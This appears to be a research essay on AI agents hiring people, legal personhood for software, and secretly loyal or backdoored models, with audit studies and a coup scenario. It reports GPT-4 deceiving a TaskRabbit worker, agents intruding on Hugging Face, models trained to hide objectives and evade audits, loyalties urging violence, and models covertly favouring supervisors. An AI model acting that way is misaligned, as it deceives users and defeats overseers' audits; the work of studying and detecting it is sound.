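Suppose an AI system that earns money online persuades a freelancer, Lena, to sign a two-year contract with a data centre to rent server space for it at $1,000 a month. It sends her the money as each bill arrives, but stops after six months. Lena owes the remaining $18,000, because someone who signs for a principal she knows has no legal existence normally becomes a party to the contract herself. She could claim reimbursement from a human client who had authorised the expense, but she has no claim against an AI system.

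The AI system is just as exposed to Lena. If she keeps the money and never signs, it cannot take her to court.

A criminal court would also consider Lena separately. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies English law to people hired by AI agents and concludes that their guilt depends on what they knew. A person who knowingly commits a crime is guilty even if no court could convict whoever gave her the job. Someone who knows nothing is an innocent agent, like the child in *R v Michael*, though wilful blindness may count as knowledge. Krook argues that there may be nobody to convict if the person hired is innocent and the AI agent planned the crime unprompted.

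A person who knowingly acted for an AI system would struggle to share the blame with it. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it had replied, "I'm impressed." Krook reports that the judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but the court punished only Chail. The aim was his own, so the chatbot was not his principal. Someone who really had carried out an AI system's plan would find that hard to prove, because any offender can say that software gave him the idea, and a chat log may show that he led the conversation.

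### Jobs on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles, which are of people looking for work, not jobs. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing on the site.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 had come through connections built for software. A person can use those connections too, but some accounts posted at a speed that suggests automation, including one that published 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker being hired.

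The site's labels do not establish whether a human or an AI agent posted a listing. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one posted through a software connection. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported a later count by MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare, who found 676 of 779 listings labelled human and 72 labelled as an AI agent or bot. There was no public data to check either label. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use AI agents post most of the listings.

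| Task and pay | Did anyone do it? | Who set the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a sign in Budapest reading "An AI hired me for this job", $70 | Yes, for two hours | Peter Weiler, an artist trying out the site |
| Walk in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it, €9 | Yes | Unknown |
| Bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at an exact time | Unknown | Apparently the man himself |
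| Design a robot shell for an account that wrote "I need a body", $90 | Unknown, though 31 people applied | Unknown |
| Phone a public library and send the answers to a computer | Unknown | Probably whoever built the system |

Mehta and Deshkumar describe the Barcelona delivery as an order that an AI agent placed with no apparent human review. Krook reprints what seems to be the same listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today". This suggests that the agent was running an errand for David and that he could have called it off.

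The Budapest job was an artist's experiment, and the sign was misleading because Weiler had decided to pay for it. There were similar stunts from the start. In launch week, an account called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who held up a sign about being paid by an AI, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that the nonsense tasks were meant to feed the hype. The company describes more ordinary uses on the website of its investor Y Combinator, including an AI-managed laundromat, but the company set the aim there.

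JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the AI agent doing the hiring usually works for a company or a developer. An injured worker or third party should therefore look for that company or developer first. The Porto and "I need a body" listings could be exceptions, but a person could have written them in a machine's voice or told a machine to write them that way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against generalising from the February study until somebody repeats it on other platforms and at other times.

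### Truth Terminal and its creator

Much more money has moved in the name of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, put on the social network X in June 2024. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin that summer, with no conditions, after it posted that it needed funds for hardware and a "stipend" for Ayrey. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the chatbot made up the Bitcoin address it supplied, so Ayrey had to create a working wallet before Andreessen could pay.

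In October 2024 an anonymous account launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on Truth Terminal's favourite theme. Ayrey asked the chatbot several times whether it endorsed the coin, got the same answer each time and approved the post. A month later the coins in circulation were worth more than $1 billion. Speculators also sent coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, hoping the chatbot would promote them, and the wallet's holdings peaked at at least $50 million.

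Ayrey says that the chatbot steers him as much as he steers it. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says it persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf". He also says that he selects among its outputs and tries to choose the one that best represents the AI's intent. Readers on X cannot check this, because they see only what he chose. Walker reports that the chatbot cannot post without Ayrey's input, so he could have stopped its endorsement of GOAT. If buyers sued over the endorsement, he would be the obvious defendant, and the chatbot's wishes would not excuse him.

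Accounts differ on who controls the money. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as writing that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, while All Global News' *Truth Terminal* says that withdrawals also need the approval of a "Truth Terminal council". According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Ayrey has since sold the chatbot's holdings of another joke coin privately, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. In early 2025 he set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to own the wallets until the law lets AI systems own property.

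MDZ reports that the first payment from Andreessen's gift was $1,000 to Ayrey himself, for access to an image generator. The price may have been fair, but a human agent who sells his own services to his principal must still disclose the conflict and get the principal's consent. If the agent doesn't, a human principal can sue. Truth Terminal cannot, and although the Truth Collective could, people run it, so any protection for the chatbot's money depends on them.

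### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that software might get most of the benefits of legal standing without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and are not normally liable for its debts. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes the first three steps:

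1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's internal rules.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as an autonomous system determines.

In the fourth step she leaves without naming a successor. The company is still a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. The software has no rights of its own, but it controls how the company uses these rights, and no human has a say in what the company does.

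The arrangement depends on whether an LLC can survive without members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that a uniform act, a model for state laws, lets an LLC continue for 90 days without any. New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement", which Bayern thinks comes close to permitting a company that never has members again. The paper adds that if legislators had wanted to prohibit memberless companies, they would have made dissolution mandatory after the 90 days.

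A judge might well disagree. In New York the period is a deadline by which the last member's representative can agree to continue the company and admit a new member. It exists so that a business doesn't have to close because its owner has died. A court would have to go against that purpose to read the period as permission for a company that nobody will ever own. Bayern has suggested avoiding this problem by having two such companies own each other, so that each has a member, but a court could object to that structure for the same reason.

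The founder may be liable too. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* points out that the law can hold a business liable for what its successor does, especially when the successor helps it evade liability. There are also practical obstacles, because the American tax authorities ask for a responsible individual before they issue a company's tax number, and banks want to identify whoever controls an account.

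In a simpler arrangement that would avoid most of these difficulties, one willing human would stay on as the LLC's member and do whatever the software proposed. Many states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), and federal ownership-reporting rules currently exempt companies created in the United States. But the human could dismiss the AI system at any time, and a victim who traced the human would have someone to question.

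### Rights for the software itself

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which considers future AI systems that are powerful and have aims that conflict with people's. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to attack first. Both sides would do better if both held back, but neither can trust the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems rights to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. The two sides could then trade, and a system that profits from trade would have something to lose by attacking.

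The argument depends on how likely trade is to continue. To use invented numbers, suppose that an attack would gain the AI system 30 units once, while trade brings it 4 units a year. If there is a 90% chance each year that trade will continue into the next, trade is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 units, and the system gains more by continuing to trade. At 80%, trade is worth only 20 units, and it gains more by attacking. Rights that the next legislature might cancel would therefore do little to prevent an attack. A system strong enough to take everything at once would also have less reason to trade.

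An AI system that could own property and make contracts could also be sued, which matters more to third parties. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), written when the European Parliament was considering "electronic persons", Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that legislators could make software a legal person, as they did companies. But they warn that people would use such persons to shield themselves, leaving victims with a defendant nobody can effectively hold to account. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a carmaker that tells an injured person to claim damages from the self-driving car, which owns nothing.

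The International Tin Council is a similar case. Governments created it with its own legal personality, and it ran out of money in 1985 while trying to support the price of tin. British courts held that its creditors could not recover its debts from the member states.

To test both positions, suppose an AI system with an aim of its own pays a freelancer to publish a lie that costs a shop $200,000. The freelancer knew it was a lie but has only $10,000. The system's operator was careless and can pay the full $200,000.

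| Legal rule | The AI system has $1 million | The AI system has nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Software is not a person | $200,000, from the operator and the freelancer | $200,000, from the operator and the freelancer |
| Software is a person, and its liability replaces the operator's | $200,000, mostly from the AI system | $10,000, from the freelancer |
| Software is a person, and the operator stays liable too | $200,000, from any of them | $200,000, from the operator and the freelancer |

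The shop loses only where personhood replaces the operator's liability and the AI system has little money, which is the case Bryson and her colleagues fear. An operator who expected trouble would try to create that situation by giving the AI system as little money as possible. Salib and Goldstein's proposal helps the shop most when the operator is bankrupt, unknown or blameless and the AI system has plenty of money. If the operator had taken every reasonable care, the shop could collect only $10,000 under present law, even if the AI system controlled a wallet containing a million dollars. The two positions are partly compatible, because a legislature could grant the rights and leave human liability as it is.

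*How to Count AIs* proposes a compromise called the "A-corp", a legal person through which AI agents would act. Like a company, it would keep its identity when its parts changed. Unlike many LLCs, it would have to disclose its owner. A victim could then sue the A-corp and find out who owned it. But if the owner could take the A-corp's earnings, the AI system would have less to lose, which would weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want to create.

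Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Such laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those states, but they may not block Bayern's, because in his scheme the legal person is the company, which the software only controls. The laws also do not help the shop in the last example when the only person it can sue is a freelancer with $10,000.

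### Errands for an unknown client

An AI system could get errands done without rights or a company, as long as it could send messages and payments. Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a terrorist attack into separate jobs, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each job is legal, and a person who did only one would know nothing of the rest. Mehta and Deshkumar observe that workers on RentAHuman see the task but not its purpose. Hackers hired by an investigator may not know who his client is, but they can describe the investigator. A worker on RentAHuman could show the police a listing, an account name and a payment, which might lead to an operator who did not know what the AI system was doing.

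Researchers have seen parts of this in a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) describes how the model, asked to get past a CAPTCHA, messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit. When he asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and he helped. The model had deceived him about who he was working for, but researchers had set the task, and one of them operated the browser for the model.

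The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for, but they recruited no one. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar have direct evidence of malicious humans but only suggestive evidence of AI agents exceeding their instructions. For example, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven programming and design jobs, perhaps without the developer's knowledge, though they cannot rule out that a person was behind it. They describe hijacking an AI agent to hire people as theoretical. No public case shows an AI system hiding a lasting aim of its own and recruiting people to serve it, so that possibility remains conjecture. The reverse deception, in which a person secretly controls the AI system, does not require more capable software.

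Marketplaces could make recruitment harder whoever is behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. The rules cover signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. But they apply to one listing at a time, so a job renting storage space and another buying tickets would probably pass. To catch Krook's plot, a marketplace would have to notice that the same client was behind both jobs, which the client could prevent by using several accounts.

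## AI agents that secretly serve someone other than their user

A person can also hide behind an AI system that other people trust. An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to work normally for whoever deploys or uses it while covertly advancing someone else's interests. Suppose the critic asks an AI assistant to help her find out who was behind the false posts. The assistant is useful in every other way, but it plays down any evidence against the company because someone trained it to protect the company. She thinks it works only for her, so she has no reason to look for another principal.

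A developer can train a model to have such a loyalty and not to admit it, using the same kind of training that shapes its ordinary behaviour. But not every outside influence on an AI system is a secret loyalty. The companies that Lee calls shadow principals influence every AI agent they sell, and most users know that a seller has interests of its own. The distinction depends largely on disclosure. When an assistant favours shops that pay its maker, this is advertising if the maker discloses the payments, but close to a secret loyalty if the maker conceals them.

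Hijacking differs from secret loyalty because it works through something the AI agent reads. Ash served a stranger only while his instructions remained in its messages or memory, whereas a secret loyalty is part of the model and persists across conversations. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also distinguishes secret loyalties from "trojans", which make a model misbehave in a few preselected ways when it meets a rare input. A fully loyal system would pursue its hidden principal's interests flexibly, including in situations nobody had planned for.

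Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. A mole in a ministry holds one post, someone had to recruit him, and he may later confess or change sides. A loyalty planted in a model is copied with it, so if a thousand offices run the model, the hidden principal has a source of influence in each without having recruited anyone there. Copying also carries a risk for the principal, because an auditor who finds the loyalty in one copy knows that every identical copy has it, whereas catching one mole may reveal nothing about the others.

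### How a loyalty could lead to a coup

Forethought is concerned with AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, which it said in April 2025 were far beyond the systems of the time. Its argument that secret loyalties could help a small group seize a country has five steps:

1. Someone is in a position to plant a loyalty. The likeliest person is an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be a senior employee, a government official or a foreign state with insiders at the company.
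2. AI systems take over the work of developing new AI systems. The executive can then order them to plant the loyalty, and no human developer has to know.
3. The loyalty spreads. Once the systems that build new models are loyal to the executive, he can have them make each new generation loyal too.
4. Auditors miss it, because the company's AI is more advanced than theirs or because the company does not let them examine the training data and the inside of the model.
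5. Armed forces and governments deploy the resulting systems widely, replacing people who might have refused an unlawful order.

Each step is plausible, but the plot needs all of them, so blocking any one could stop it.

Each additional accomplice makes a plot more likely to be exposed. If every accomplice had an independent 10% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), a plot with twenty accomplices would have an 88% chance of exposure (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a plot with two would have a 19% chance. Forethought notes that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and it regards people's reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power. An AI workforce loyal to one person would remove much of that check.

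Forethought mentions deniability only in passing, but its argument suggests how the beneficiary could deny involvement. If he told nobody, no accomplice like Oliver North could testify against him. He could call the model's bias an accident of training, or say that an enemy had planted it to discredit him. Investigators would find it hard to rule out either explanation from the model's behaviour alone. He would be less safe if the AI systems that did the work kept logs, because the logs might contain his order in his own words.

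### Colleagues, retraining and audits

One objection is that too many people work on a model for anyone to alter it in secret. Some prepare data, others write and review code, and others test the result. In 2025, Forethought largely accepted this for the systems of the time, judging that it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed. But it worries that automation will remove those people. Forethought recommends keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages, but an executive who wanted to plant a loyalty would have a reason to abolish the teams and could justify doing so by pointing out that they slow the work down.

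The AI systems that replace them might also object. Forethought thinks other models might detect and oppose the first attempt to plant a loyalty, and some of the AI agents that Keluskar and colleagues tested reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. An executive with access to a model without such safeguards would face less resistance.

Developers also keep training a model after its basic behaviour is in place, and a loyalty would have to survive that training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviours persisted through safety training. But those behaviours had fixed triggers, and a flexible loyalty may be more fragile. Lamerton and Roger found that even a narrow loyalty took far more training to instil than a fixed trigger, and that it appeared less reliably in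 conversations unlike the ones used to teach it. Forethought's scenario assumes that loyal AI systems would do the later training and so could try to preserve the loyalty.

If neither colleagues nor retraining stops the plot, much depends on whether auditors can find the loyalty.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training), so it served no outside principal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Forethought gives a different number of teams, and reports that every team that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

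Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the search many times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

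With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write many varied text fragments for the model under investigation to continue. Tools for examining the inside of a model did less well. One of them, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have.

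The rates also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real culprit's model would resemble. All these averages cover every behaviour tested, including constant flattery, which is much easier to notice than a bias in favour of one country.

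The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers shows how an auditor might discover a beneficiary without knowing whom to suspect. Conversation alone rarely exposed it, but when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

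These success rates may overstate what an auditor could do in practice. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could guess ten times. Real auditors would probably examine many models with no planted behaviour, and an investigator that always listed ten suspicions would wrongly flag those too.

Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty more directly by altering small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The auditors, who could not look inside the models, used five techniques, including asking direct questions and making a model continue a text. They collected 30 replies from each model for each technique.

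| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that set off the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The zeros are discouraging, particularly in the third row, where the auditors already knew when the loyalty would appear. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation had worked well on the bias towards Anthropic, but here it revealed nothing until the auditors knew the politician's name. The 17% in the last row is less discouraging than it looks, because it is a share of replies, not of audits. An auditor who gets five incriminating replies out of thirty has found the loyalty, if he recognises it. In the experiment, people who knew what the loyalty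 looked like confirmed each of these replies.

An auditor who doesn't suspect anyone in particular could test many possible beneficiaries and see which one the model favours. With 100 names, 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 200,000 conversations for a single model. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely suspects. The search still fails if the real beneficiary isn't on the list.

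Comparing names is essential because ordinary models can also look loyal. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of audits before it was altered and 40% afterwards. In a separate test of the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the right politician and 4% to 8% to each of four others. That difference is useful evidence, but the samples were small.

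Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven of the 100 got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. A single correct warning could be enough to start an investigation. But a skilled culprit might disguise the material, and a company with something to hide could give the auditor different data from what it had used.

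### From the loyalty to the culprit

Even an auditor who is certain that a model favours someone can't tell from that alone who arranged it. The politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment would have benefited from the loyalty, but the researchers planted it. Outside a laboratory, an admirer might plant a loyalty without asking the person it benefits, much as John Poindexter acted on what he believed Reagan wanted. A rival might plant one to cause a scandal. An auditor could also name the wrong beneficiary. One of Lamerton and Roger's models also responded to other politicians in about a fifth of test conversations, mostly ones who shared political traits with the intended politician.

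The bias may also have arisen without anyone planting it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests of eight leading models from different developers, in which AI systems worked inside an organisation and reported to a human supervisor. Without being told to, the models leaned towards the supervisor's personal interests in their recommendations, and often presented the result as objective business advice. If the company's own AI agent shielded its chief executive from criticism, an investigator would have to rule out this kind of bias before accusing him of planting a loyalty.

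To find the culprit, investigators need records of how the model was developed. Forethought recommends that auditors see the training data, the code and its commit history, which records each change. It also recommends logging other parts of development and taking a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string calculated from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them.

| Record | What it could show | What it might leave open |
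|---|---|---|
| Training data and where it came from | Which material taught the loyalty, and who supplied it | Whether the supplier knew what it would do |
| Commit history | Which account changed the training code, and when | Who was using the account, and on whose orders |
| Logs of access to the model | Who could have copied or replaced it | What each of them did, if the log records only the access |
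| Fingerprints taken after training | Whether anyone altered the model later | Who did so, or whether it was already loyal |
| Logs of AI systems that helped to build the model | What people told those systems to do | Instructions given elsewhere |

Suppose the fingerprint of a deployed model doesn't match the one its developer stored after training. Investigators then know that someone has since altered or replaced the model. The access log shows that three people could have done it, and the commit history shows that one of them, an engineer, wrote code for an unexplained extra round of training. She may say that someone stole her password or that her manager told her to do it. Investigators must then check her story, as they would a nominee's.

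If AI systems did the work, there may be no engineer to question, so the logs of the systems' instructions matter more. The company holds those logs, and the executive who could order the planting could probably also have them deleted. Forethought therefore argues that security measures must work against even the most senior insiders, and proposes storing fingerprints in several safe places. If an independent auditor also received a copy of each log entry as it was made, the executive could not erase the record without the auditor's help. He could still keep his order out of the log if he had access to a system that recorded nothing.
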